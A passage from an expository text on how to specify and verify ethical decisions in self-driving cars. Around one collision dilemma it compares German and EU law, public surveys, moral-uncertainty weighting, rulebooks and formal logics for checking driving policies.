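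A specification should therefore state whether the correct action depends on the true risks or on the car's estimates. If the car that minimises expected deaths estimates 0.22 when the true figure is 0.30, it can apply its rule correctly and still choose the wrong action by the true figures. An inspector who can see the estimate can trace the fault to perception. A learned policy that goes straight from camera images to steering may contain no such estimate. A tester then has to compare its action with the true risks, which are available in a simulation, where the tester sets them, but not on a real street.

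## Choosing one standard when ethical theories disagree

Counting deaths, limiting the worst risk and refusing to redirect danger lead to three different actions beside the parade float, and the car can take only one. A manufacturer could choose a standard by consulting the law, asking the public, or giving each theory some weight and combining them. Whichever method it uses, the standard has to work in situations that its writers didn't foresee.

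### The German ethics code

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car-industry executives to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules. Rule 5 asks engineers to keep cars out of dilemmas through better sensors and brakes, defensive driving and, if necessary, restricting cars to traffic they can control. On the street with the float, that mostly means approaching more slowly.

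Rule 7 ranks human life above animals and property, so a car must accept damage to property if this prevents injury to people. The commission knew that the rule could lead to bad outcomes, for instance if a damaged road tanker spilled its oil. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases.

The commission was much less willing to standardise choices between one human life and another. Under Rule 8, these choices depend on the specific situation, and nobody can program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". The reason comes from German criminal law, under which a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find the driver not culpable. The court judges one person after the event, knowing the circumstances, while a programmer has to decide in advance for every car.

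*How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) makes the same point about an example from 1915. The German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can no longer stop and has people ahead, to the left and to the right. Kohler thought the driver should certainly not be liable to punishment for steering towards one of them. That does not mean a legislator should have cars programmed to do the same.

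Rule 9 deals with the victims:

- The car may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The ban on offsetting and the permission for general programming seem to contradict each other. The commission reconciles them by looking at what people know beforehand. If a program lowers every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest when they set out, including those it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify in advance. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview from the Technical University of Munich,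 a member of the commission contrasts this with shooting down a hijacked airliner, where the victims are identifiable people on board. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2006 that the state may not do this to save people on the ground.

This is close to the consequentialist's reply to the motorcyclist, but the commission also requires that everyone's risk decrease equally. A program that swerved towards motorcyclists whenever that saved lives overall would probably not meet this requirement, since people who ride every day would benefit less than others or even be worse off.

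The commission also refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It allows a possible exception when several lives are already in imminent danger, because it then seems reasonable to choose the action that kills the fewest people. The members could not agree on this exception and recommended further study.

The parade float case falls into that gap. The two people on the road are already in danger and the motorcyclist is not, so on a narrow reading the exception doesn't apply and the car should brake in lane (A). Kirchmair thinks the exception covers cases like Kohler's, in which the car will kill somebody whichever way it turns. On that reading, the exception could favour swerving towards the motorcyclist (B). The rule about uninvolved people counts against hitting the bystander on the pavement (C), but the two people lying on the road may be just as uninvolved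 in traffic as he is.

### The wording of German and EU law

Parliament turned part of the code into law in 2021. Section 1e(2) of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909), the German road traffic act, requires cars with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight those lives further by personal characteristics.

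The German text uses *Schädigung* (harm) in the clause on protected interests and *Gefährdung* (endangerment) in the clause on human lives, but Kirchmair's English translation uses "harm" in both. The difference matters for the float because the ban on weighting applies as soon as lives are at risk, and each action there imposes a risk of death without making a death certain. The amended text of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909) from the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, as of May 2026, keeps the same wording.

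Kirchmair points out that parliament adopted the commission's ban on weighing people by personal features but left out the ban on offsetting victims against one another. It also did not require cars to save the greater number. A car that always braked in its lane, one that minimised expected deaths and one that minimised the highest individual risk could all comply with these clauses.

German constitutional law may narrow the choice. Most German legal scholars think the constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids offsetting lives, which counts against B. Kirchmair doubts that this interpretation should bind the rest of Europe. The right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to take precautions against deadly risks, and he argues that this gives minimising harm a prominent role, possibly even where it means offsetting lives.

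The EU has similar clauses. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, on a fixed route or as self-parking cars. Where a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system must not provide for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The next point forbids prioritizing the protection of people inside the vehicle over that of people outside. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change either clause.

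Germany adopted a version of the rule on occupants in an ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr (2022). Kirchmair calls it the "Mercedes rule", because a representative of the company had announced that its self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

These clauses apply to unforeseen cases more easily than a list of approved answers, because they restrict which differences between people may affect the choice. A tester can run the same simulated scene twice, with a young pedestrian and then an old one at identical risk, and check that the car does the same thing. For the rule on occupants, the tester can swap the risks of people inside and outside the car. But a policy can pass every such comparison and still choose any of A, B or C beside the float.

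The wording of both laws is hard to apply to a learned driving policy. They forbid a system to "provide for" weighting, which suggests a deliberate design decision. But a policy might brake later for children because its training data contained few of them, putting children at greater risk even though nobody designed it to. A verifier concerned with the clause's purpose should test for such effects, whatever the designers intended.

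The other difficulty is that the EU regulation also requires manufacturers to take the vulnerability of road users into account. This clearly covers the difference between a pedestrian and someone in a car. But an old pedestrian is also more likely to die in a given impact than a young one. If a planner used this fact to estimate risk, the car's choice would change with the person's age, even though one could argue that estimating a risk differs from valuing a life.

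The regulation's general requirement for emergency manoeuvres covers only "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenarios. Its definition of critical scenarios includes unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability, so a very rare event can still count. An overturned float with two people beside it may not have been foreseen, but a pedestrian hidden by an obstacle is foreseeable, and the regulation mentions hidden pedestrians when it requires anticipatory driving. It therefore gives fairly clear guidance on the car's speed but hardly any on the last 12 metres.

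The 2026 amendment is stricter for self-parking cars. It limits their speed to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. At 30 km/h, the car in the parade float case would need about 8.5 m to stop and would have 12 m. The speed limit removes the dilemma, though few people would accept it on every road.

### A duty of care to every road user

J. Christian Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, and colleagues at Ford proposed a standard based on the duties that drivers already have. An automated car would owe a duty of care to all other road users, as a human driver does, and would meet it mainly by obeying traffic law. It could break a traffic rule only to avoid a collision, for example by crossing a solid line when another car swings into its lane, and it could not avoid one collision by causing another with somebody else.

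Under this view, the answer for the parade float is A. Both swerves take the car out of its lane and change whom it hits without avoiding a collision. The duty also applies before the emergency, so a car that approached the wreck too fast had already breached that duty. Unforeseen cases pose no special problem, because the car only has to determine whether a collision-free path exists and, if none does, brake within the rules.

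German law is stricter in one respect. A car that can continue its journey only by breaking a traffic rule must stop in a safe place and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor. This works when a delivery van is blocking the lane, but there is no time for it when the car will hit somebody in less than a second.

Read literally, the proposal would forbid the car from leaving its lane and scraping an empty parked car to spare two people, which conflicts with Rule 7 of the German code. It could be amended to let the car break a rule to replace a more severe collision with a milder one, but the milder collision probably has to be one that damages only property. Few people would object to ranking parked cars below pedestrians. If the exception also covered collisions that endanger people, the car could swerve towards one person to spare two, and the theories disagree about that case.

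Even then, the answer is not neutral between the theories. It matches the prohibition on redirecting danger, and a consequentialist would object that the car should not brake into twenty people to spare one. The duty-of-care view has the advantage of extending a standard that courts already apply to human drivers. Wright argued that only a legitimate public authority can settle a conflict between rights, and traffic law at least comes from such an authority.

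### Asking the public

In the best-known surveys, people's answers depended heavily on how many pedestrians a car would save by sacrificing its passenger. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States. In one of them, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When only one pedestrian would be saved, approval of the sacrifice averaged 23%.

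The researchers also asked people how likely they were to buy such cars, on a scale from 0 to 100. For a car carrying the respondent and a family member, the median answer was 50 if the car protected its passengers and 19 if it minimised deaths. When asked about regulation, people gave a median likelihood of 59 for buying an unregulated car and 21 for buying one that the government required to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and his colleagues warned that such a requirement could cause more deaths overall by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

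A regulator who wanted to follow public preference would therefore have to choose between people's moral judgements and their preferences as car buyers. The moral judgements seem the better guide, since the pedestrians a car endangers have no say in which car its owner buys. The EU rule on occupants is also consistent with them. Still, a standard that kept people in more dangerous cars would be bad even on consequentialist grounds.

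*The Moral Machine Experiment*, by Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza, Richard Kim and colleagues (2018), reports a much larger experiment. The researchers built a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked them to choose between two outcomes that would kill different characters. Each session had thirteen such choices. The scenarios varied nine factors, including how many people died, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

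"The Moral Machine Experiment" measured each preference by how much a single factor changed the probability that visitors to its website would spare a character. That probability was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. These preferences varied between three broad groups of countries. The preference for the young, for instance, was weaker in a group that included many Asian countries.

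The German code, German law and the EU regulation forbid cars to consider age, among other features, so a car that followed the Moral Machine's majority would be illegal. Removing only the forbidden factors would let the law set part of the standard, and someone would still have to explain why the car should follow the majority on how many people to save but not on their age.

Critics also object that visitors had to choose one group and could not answer that the car should treat both alike. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered that option in 2020, most people chose it for features such as age and sex, so some of the original preferences may reflect its absence. A defender could reply that people may choose equal treatment because it is the respectable answer. A car that has to hit somebody can still follow that answer by choosing without regard to age.

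The Moral Machine's sample was self-selected, and most respondents who gave demographic details were college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. Better sampling could correct this. A more serious problem for the parade float case is that every outcome in the Moral Machine was certain. It measured whether people would rather kill one person or two, which provides no evidence on whether they would prefer one risk of 0.45 to two of 0.30. Krügel and Uhl asked about risks and found that most people did not simply want the lowest probability of an accident.

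Kirchmair adds that a preference for saving five over one in simple cases doesn't justify a general rule to save the greater number. Foot and Thomson were puzzled because small changes to a case reverse people's judgements even when the numbers stay the same. A survey that varies only the numbers would not detect these reversals.

Critics of surveys sometimes overstate what their defenders claim. Awad and his colleagues presented their results as useful for policymakers to know, since citizens may refuse to use cars whose choices they reject. Kirchmair likewise thinks that surveys alone cannot set the standard, but that it would be a mistake to ignore a clear and valid result. On this view, a regulator can use a survey to predict whether people will reject a standard, but the result doesn't make the standard right or wrong.

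Surveys alone also give no answer for cases they didn't include. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu, Snehalkumar Gaikwad, Edmond Awad and colleagues tried to fill this gap with data from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. They modeled each person's preferences as weights on features of the outcomes, then combined these models into one that estimates how those people would have voted on a new dilemma. The combined model can rank any outcomes that its features describe, including combinations that no visitor saw. But it cannot account for a feature that the website never varied, such as how likely each person was to die.

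### Giving each theory some weight

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask what someone should do when unsure which moral theory is true. They represent the person's confidence in each theory as a credence, a number between 0 and 1, and the credences add up to 1. *Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty* (Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim, 2017) applies this approach to the people who program self-driving cars.

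Suppose a safety team has a credence of 0.4 that the car should cause the least total harm, 0.3 that it should minimise the highest individual risk, and 0.3 that it must not redirect danger onto people who are not already in it. The simplest method is to follow the theory with the highest credence, which here is least total harm, so the car chooses B, the motorcyclist.

This method ignores 60% of the team's credence, all of which counts against B. Its result also depends on how the team divides up the theories. If half of those who favour least total harm want to count only deaths and the other half want to include injuries, the 0.4 splits into two theories at 0.2 each. Neither is now the most credible, so the car no longer follows them, even if both recommend B and nobody has changed their mind about what the car should do.

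The main alternative treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Each theory $j$ assigns a moral cost $m_j(a)$ to each action, and the car minimises the average, weighted by the credences $q_j$:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_j q_j\, m_j(a)$$

The penalty can be the expected number of deaths under least total harm, and the highest risk to any one person under the contractualist rule. The prohibition has no natural unit, so we write $k$ for the penalty for breaking it, measured in deaths.

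| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Lowest worst risk | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| No redirecting of danger | 0.3 | 0 | $k$ | $k$ |
| Expected moral cost | | 0.33 | 0.315 + 0.3$k$ | 0.275 + 0.3$k$ |

With these costs the car never chooses B, the action that the most credible theory recommends. C is always cheaper by 0.04, because both actions break the prohibition and C does much better on the worst risk while doing only slightly worse on total harm. The choice between A and C depends on $k$. C costs less than A if

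$$0.3k < 0.33 - 0.275 = 0.055$$

which means that $k$ must be less than about 0.18. If breaking the prohibition is as bad as a 10% chance of a death, the car should swerve into the wall. If it is as bad as a 20% chance, the car should brake in lane.

The result that B never wins depends on a second exchange rate. The table treats one unit of the highest individual risk as equal to one expected death. If that unit counted for less than a third of an expected death, B would rank ahead of C, and the car would choose B whenever $k$ was low enough. At the original rate, B could win only if the credence in least total harm were more than four times the credence in the contractualist rule.

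### Why driving data cannot set the exchange rate

Crash records show how often people die at different impact speeds, so they could improve the risk estimates in the table, but they provide no evidence about $k$. If one safety team sets $k$ at 0.1 and another at 0.3, they can still agree on every probability and predict the same deaths from each action, so no crash could show that either team's choice of $k$ was wrong.

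Recordings of human drivers would not settle the correct value of $k$ either. They might show how often drivers swerve, but a driver with less than a second to act is mostly reacting. Even a considered choice would show only that driver's preference, and using it to set $k$ would assume that drivers choose correctly. We could survey people about what value they would set, but the objections to public preference would apply again. The credences raise the same problem, since driving data cannot measure them.

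Somebody therefore has to choose $k$, and it helps to work out what a value implies in other cases. Suppose $k$ is 1, so that breaking the prohibition is as bad as one death, and $n$ people lie beside the float at a risk of 0.30 each. Braking in lane has a loss of 0.12$n$ + 0.09, while swerving into the wall has a loss of 0.575, so the car brakes in lane for up to four people and swerves for five or more. A safety team or a regulator can discuss whether the car should switch at five people more easily than they can discuss $k$ in the abstract.

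Some deontologists would reject any finite value of $k$, because they think that no number of lives saved can justify breaking the prohibition. But if $k$ is infinite, the car brakes in lane as long as the prohibition has any credence, even 0.001. A theory that almost nobody on the team believes would then decide every case in which it forbids an action. To avoid this, supporters of the method have to cap $k$ or exclude theories with very low credence, and an absolutist could fairly object that a capped $k$ no longer represents their theory.

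Another response is to rescale the theories so that the gap between the best and worst action is the same for each. Expected deaths differ by 0.15 between the best and worst actions, so breaking the prohibition also counts as much as 0.15 expected deaths, and the car chooses C. But the weight of the prohibition then depends on the situation. With twenty people beside the float, expected deaths range from 0.45 to 6, so breaking the same prohibition in the same way would count as much as 5.55 expected deaths.

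### Voting between theories

William MacAskill proposed in *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem* (2016) that theories that only rank actions could vote on which to take, which would avoid the need for $k$. Simple majority voting fails in the float case because each action loses to another. A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4, since only least total harm ranks B higher. B beats C by 0.4 to 0.3, since the prohibition ranks them equally. C beats A by 0.7 to 0.3.

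MacAskill favoured a points system, the Borda count. Under each theory, an action gets one point for every action ranked below it and half a point for every tie. Its score is the sum of these points, weighted by the credence in each theory. C scores highest with 1.15 points, against 0.95 for B and 0.90 for A.

Adding a fourth action, braking in lane slightly less hard, changes the result. Every theory ranks it below A, so there is no reason to choose it, but its presence gives A an extra point under every theory. A now wins with 1.90 points, against 1.85 for C and 1.35 for B. Planners such as the one by Geisslinger and colleagues generate many candidate trajectories, so the winner could depend on how many near-copies of each manoeuvre the software produces. MacAskill recognised this kind of problem and suggested weighting the options so that near-copies count as one. Someone must then decide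 which trajectories are near-copies, and if a learned policy outputs only one trajectory, the tester must also supply the alternatives.

These choices don't matter where the theories agree. If the two people on the road each face a risk of 0.22, as in the earlier example, braking in lane is best under all three rules, whatever the credences and the value of $k$. A manufacturer can therefore identify which parts of its standard follow from every theory under consideration and which depend on numbers it chose, and publish those numbers. If the car swerves when the risk is 0.22, the manufacturer cannot defend the swerve by citing disagreement between the theories.

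## Writing the standard in a form a machine can check

After a manufacturer chooses a standard, an engineer has to translate it into terms a computer can evaluate. A planner that receives positions and speeds cannot apply an instruction like "drive carefully where the view is blocked." The engineer has to decide which measurable quantities the instruction refers to and what values violate it. These decisions can change which action counts as correct, so a verifier should examine the translation as closely as the car.

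### From a sentence to a score

The speed at which the car approached the wreck is a good place to start, because the ethical theories hardly disagree about it. A careful driver goes slowly enough to stop for somebody hidden behind the float. With a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², a car travelling at speed $v$ needs $0.5v + v^2/16$ metres to stop. If $s$ is the distance to the nearest place where an unseen person could be, the requirement is

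$$\mathbf{G}\,(0.5v + v^2/16 \le s)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{G}$ ("globally") means that the statement in brackets holds at every moment. It belongs to signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. A program can evaluate the formula on a recording or a simulation. It can also score how badly a car broke the rule, using the largest amount by which the stopping distance exceeded $s$. Just before the two people come into view, the car in the parade float case needs 19 m to stop and has 12 m, so its score is 7 m. At 37 km/h its score would be zero.

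The formula leaves out most of what "carefully" means to a driving instructor, such as watching for feet under parked cars. Whoever writes the code that computes $s$ must also make the hardest judgement, which is where an unseen person could be, and so decides how careful the car is. If $s$ covers every parked van, the car will crawl through town, but if it covers only overturned floats, the rule is nearly useless.

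Some rules are too vague to formalise. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, formalised part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules proposed by Intel's Mobileye division. They left out two rules for this reason, and those two matter most in the parade float case. One requires cars to be careful in areas with limited visibility, and the other requires them to avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another.

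Even a precise rule usually has several reasonable versions. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, wrote 19 driving rules as formulas and tried alternatives for some of them. Their rule about the correct side of the road normally covers the car's whole outline. When they applied it only to the car's centre, the preferred trajectory changed in 69 comparisons. They also changed how the software decides which vehicles count as in front or to the side. This altered only 23 preferences but changed the deciding rule in 251 comparisons, so an auditor who looked only at the car's choices would have missed most of its effect.

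### What a rulebook is

Rules conflict, so a specification also needs priorities. A group led by Andrea Censi introduced rulebooks for this purpose in 2019. A rule is a function

$$r : \Xi \to \mathbb{R}_{\ge 0}$$

where $\Xi$ is the set of possible trajectories, including those of the other road users. The function gives each trajectory a violation score, and a score of zero means full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules together with a preorder on them, which records their priorities. A preorder is a relation that holds between every rule and itself and that carries over: if $r_1$ ranks at least as high as $r_2$, and $r_2$ at least as high as $r_3$, then $r_1$ ranks at least as high as $r_3$. It doesn't have to compare every pair. One rule may outrank another, the two may rank equally, or the rulebook may not rank them against each other at all.

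Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as trajectory $y$ if, for every rule $r$ with $r(x) > r(y)$, there is a higher-priority rule $r'$ with $r'(x) < r'(y)$. In other words, $x$ may do worse than $y$ on a rule only if it does better on a more important one.

In a weighted sum, enough small violations can outweigh a serious one. Under a rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions above passenger comfort, no amount of discomfort can justify a collision. A strict ranking, or lexicographic order, also has this property, but it requires the designer to rank every pair of rules, whereas a rulebook can leave some pairs unranked. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as a possible example of an unranked pair, although the German code ranks both only below human life.

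### Three rulebooks for the parade float

The earlier verdicts on the parade float need three rules. As before, A is braking in lane, B is swerving towards the motorcyclist and C is swerving into the wall.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_D$: expected deaths | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| $r_M$: highest individual risk | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| $r_N$: largest risk added to anyone not already in danger | 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

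Writing $>$ for "has priority over", the three standards become:

- Consequentialist: $r_D > r_M$, which selects B.
- Contractualist: $r_M > r_D$, which selects C.
- Prohibition on redirecting danger: $r_N > r_D$, which selects A.

The lower rule in each rulebook only breaks ties. A designer could add rules for lane keeping and comfort below it without changing any of these verdicts.

No choice of weights in the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues could produce A, because its cost function had no term for the prohibition. Adding one would make A possible, but the weight required grows with the number of people on the road. If the car minimises $r_D + w\,r_N$, it brakes in lane for two people when $w$ is above 0.4. For twenty people, each at a risk of 0.30, $w$ must be above 22. The rulebook selects A in all these cases. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out more generally, in *Lexicographic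 Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, that a strict ranking usually has no equivalent set of weights, and that engineers have to retune weights from one scenario to the next. A consequentialist would say the problem is that the rulebook selects A even when twenty people are at risk.

A safety team that couldn't agree on a theory might include all three rules and leave them unranked. Each action then does better than each of the others on at least one rule, so all three are optimal under the rulebook. This records the disagreement accurately, but the car still has to act. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) relies on a theorem that any rulebook can be refined into a strict ranking that contradicts none of its preferences, and its planning algorithm uses the refined version. For the parade float, the refinement would determine who is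 put at risk, even if an engineer regarded it as a technical step. A verifier should therefore ask for the ranking that the software uses.

The prohibition loses more of its meaning than the other two standards when written in a form a machine can check. Its score compares what the car did with what would have happened if it had braked in lane. A recording of B shows a motorcyclist in danger, but not that he would have been safe if the car had braked. The tester has to simulate that alternative, so the score's accuracy depends on the simulation's.

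The score also turns a prohibition into a matter of degree. If the car couldn't brake in lane, $r_N$ would favour C over B, because 0.25 is less than 0.45. An absolutist might object that both are simply forbidden. An engineer could respect that by scoring every violation as 1, but then B and C would tie, and the car would choose B because it has fewer expected deaths. Whether the car heads for the motorcyclist or the wall would therefore depend on how violations are scored.

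### Adding risk and thresholds

The scores in the table above are already risks. Ordinary rulebooks score completed trajectories, in which each person has either died or survived, but a planner has to choose before it knows the outcome. Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks therefore start from the whole distribution of violation scores that a trajectory might produce. Each rule gets a risk measure $\rho$, which summarises that distribution as one number, and a threshold $\gamma$ for how much risk is acceptable. The new score of a planned trajectory $\tau$ is

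$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho(r_\tau) - \gamma,\ 0\}$$

where $r_\tau$ is the uncertain violation score. The measure can be the average, the worst case, or the average over some worst fraction of outcomes, which is known as the conditional value at risk. Different rules can use different measures. The distribution also depends on what the car does, since other people react to it.

Wongpiromsarn illustrates this with a car driving at 15 m/s towards a group of people on the pavement 25 m ahead. The violation score for a collision is the square of the impact speed.

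| Plan | Chance that somebody steps out | Score if they do | Average score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.001 | 225 | 0.225 | 225 |
| Slow gently | 0.010 | 175 | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brake hard | 0.020 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep speed, move over 1 m | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping speed, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross, so it is worse on average, though better in the worst case. If the designer tolerates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, keeping speed is the best plan, since it breaks no other rule. If not, the choice between braking hard and moving over depends on how much deviation from the lane the designer accepts. Slowing gently is best under some settings, such as judging plans by their worst case with a threshold of 175. But under that threshold, hitting a pedestrian at about 48 km/h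 is not a violation, which a reader of the specification could easily overlook.

Thresholds fix two problems with the simpler rulebooks. Under a strict priority, a difference of 0.0001 expected deaths overrides every lower-priority rule, whereas with a threshold the car stops trying to reduce risk once it is acceptable. Thresholds also provide the cut-off for serious risk that the prohibition on redirecting danger needed.

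However, they again require someone to choose numbers. Suppose the consequentialist rulebook allows up to 0.50 expected deaths. B and C then both score zero on that rule, and the tie-breaking rule selects C. If the limit is 0.40, the car chooses B again. The risk measure needs similar care. In the worst case, two people die under A, one under B and two under C, so a worst-case measure of deaths favours B. A contractualist who asked for "the worst case" would probably have meant the worst-off person and expected C.

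*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, from September 2026, presents an algorithm for finding a good plan under such a rulebook. The algorithm divides the space of possible plans into boxes and calculates the lowest and highest risk that any plan in each box could have. It discards boxes that cannot contain the best plan and splits the rest. When time runs out, it returns a plan and, for each rule, a bound on how far that plan could be from the best one. In a simulated motorway merge, it took about 370 risk evaluations and 50 ms, not counting the time spent on the evaluations.

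The bounds depend on knowing how fast the risk can change as the plan changes. In the merge test, Wongpiromsarn estimated this from sampled pairs of plans and added a safety margin. The bounds are therefore not proven, because the risk could change faster between the samples. The search also covered only eight numbers, which described the shape of the merge. The same search would be infeasible over the millions of parameters in a learned driving policy, so for now the method is more useful for working out what a policy should have done.

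### Comparing rulebooks with human judgement

ScenicRules is the largest attempt so far to build a rulebook for driving and compare it with what people prefer. Its 19 rules cover collisions, distances to other road users, lane keeping, speed, progress and comfort. Because 19 rules allow more than $10^{35}$ possible orders, Chang and colleagues sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups, with the safety-critical rules at the top and comfort near the bottom.

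They tested the ranking on Reasonable Crowd, a public dataset of 92 driving scenarios in which people compared pairs of trajectories. The dataset didn't support the rules on progress and comfort, which left five groups of rules. The rulebook matched the majority preference in 80.9% of comparisons. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, matched it in 82.3% after being trained on the preferences. The typical annotator agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time, so neither method had much room to improve.

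The researchers then gave each scenario its own ranking. They kept the safety-critical group at the top and used a search procedure that swapped the other four for as long as agreement improved. Agreement rose to 85.1% when the procedure could swap only neighbouring groups and to 86.0% when it could swap any two. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. Under the general rulebook, the car should change lanes to keep its distance, but most people wanted it to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had created the problem. None of the 19 rules takes into account who caused a violation.

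The improvement holds for these scenarios but is weak evidence about new ones. The procedure accepted a swap only if it raised agreement with the recorded preferences, so it could hardly have done worse than the general ranking. More importantly, nobody has recorded preferences for an unforeseen situation. A verifier would have to use the general ranking or decide which known scenario the new one resembles. Classifying the float as "pedestrians ahead" or "blocked lane" could lead to different rankings, and no rule determines which description is right.

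Such tuning wouldn't help with the last 12 metres, because the choice there is mostly between collisions, and the procedure never reordered the safety-critical rules. The 19 rules treat collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, separately from collisions with vehicles. If the motorcyclist counts as a vehicle and the rule on vulnerable road users has priority, the car should choose B, the only action that hits no pedestrian. If he counts as a vulnerable road user, the scores depend on the energy of each collision. The rules barely account for the passenger, because hitting the wall violates only rules such as those on leaving the road and braking harshly. The list was never meant for cases like this, but a manufacturer that adopted it would be taking a position on how to resolve such cases.

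The benchmark also includes scenarios for testing driving systems. Two hundred cover ordinary traffic. The researchers chose these so that every other combination of manoeuvres and positions in their scheme differs from a chosen one in at most two features. Another 27 scenarios reconstruct near-accidents from collision reports published by California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The researchers ran a conventional planner and a policy trained by reinforcement learning 30 times in each scenario, varying the speeds and distances.

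The learned policy broke at least one rule in 93 to 98% of runs, depending on the type of scenario, and the conventional planner in 77 to 99%. These figures sound worse than they are, because even a slight deviation from the centre of the lane counts as a violation. The average error score is more informative because it gives more weight to higher-priority rules. The learned policy scored worse than the conventional planner in ordinary traffic but better in near-accidents. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, it scored 0.25 against the planner's 0.47. The score depends only on which rules the car broke, so hitting two people adds no more to it than hitting one.

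### Obligations in deontic logic

A rulebook compares trajectories, but it cannot state that the car *ought* to do something. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas distinguish four statements: the car will change lanes, it can change lanes, it sees to it that it changes lanes, and it ought to change lanes. Ordinary temporal logic handles the first two. If engineers used its symbol for "necessarily" to mean "obligatory", they could infer that every obligation is fulfilled, and they could never reason about what a car should do after breaking one. Deontic logic, which formalizes obligation, permission and prohibition, avoids these problems.

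The version they use, by the philosopher John Horty, represents the future as a branching tree. Each complete branch is a possible history and has a numerical value. An action narrows down the possible histories. The car sees to it that something happens if it happens in every history the car's action leaves open. An action is optimal unless some alternative is better whatever other road users do. The car ought to ensure something if every optimal action guarantees it.

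Writing rules in this logic exposed problems that are hard to see in their English wording. One of the Mobileye rules requires that right of way "is given, not taken". In the obvious formalisation, a car sliding through a junction on a wet road must make everybody else give way to it, because it has no other way to comply. The researchers replaced this with a duty not to proceed unless given the right of way. Mobileye also holds that a car is responsible only for potential accidents between itself and another car. In the researchers' formalisation, this allows a car to cause a crash between two cars behind it by braking repeatedly for no reason.

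The researchers then wrote a program that checks whether a system has a given obligation. They applied it to a hand-designed motorway controller from 2004, which had a small number of states such as merging, cruising and exiting. The program showed that the car had no obligation to avoid collisions from most states, since another driver could always hit it. When the researchers gave yielding a high value and added a second car that normally avoided collisions, the first car was obliged not to collide in the next step. When they changed the values so that not yielding was also optimal, that obligation disappeared and the first car was permitted to drive aggressively.

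In this logic, the car's obligations are whatever all the optimal actions guarantee. There is always at least one optimal action, so the car can meet all its obligations at once. Beside the parade float, the car cannot guarantee that nobody is endangered, so it has no obligation to do so, and the dilemma disappears. That may suit a controller, which needs an instruction it can follow, but the logic no longer distinguishes a car that did nothing wrong from one that did the least bad thing available.

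### Checking and repairing a learned policy

The 2021 logic ignores probabilities, which makes it awkward for learned policies. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a version called expected act utilitarian deontic logic, in which the best actions are those with the highest expected value. They also extend it from single actions to whole policies. In their main example, a drone carries hazardous material to a hospital in strong wind and should avoid a playground. They write the obligation as

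$$\otimes[\alpha\ \textit{s-stit}: P_{\ge 0.75}(\neg\Diamond\,\textit{playground})]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the drone, $\otimes$ means "ought", *s-stit* means "sees to it by its strategy", and $\Diamond$ means "eventually". The drone ought to follow a policy under which it has at least a 75% chance of never flying over the playground.

The checking algorithm needs a finite model of the world, with a list of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what follows, and the rewards. It then works as follows:

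1. It calculates the policy with the highest expected reward.
2. It deletes every action that this policy would not take.
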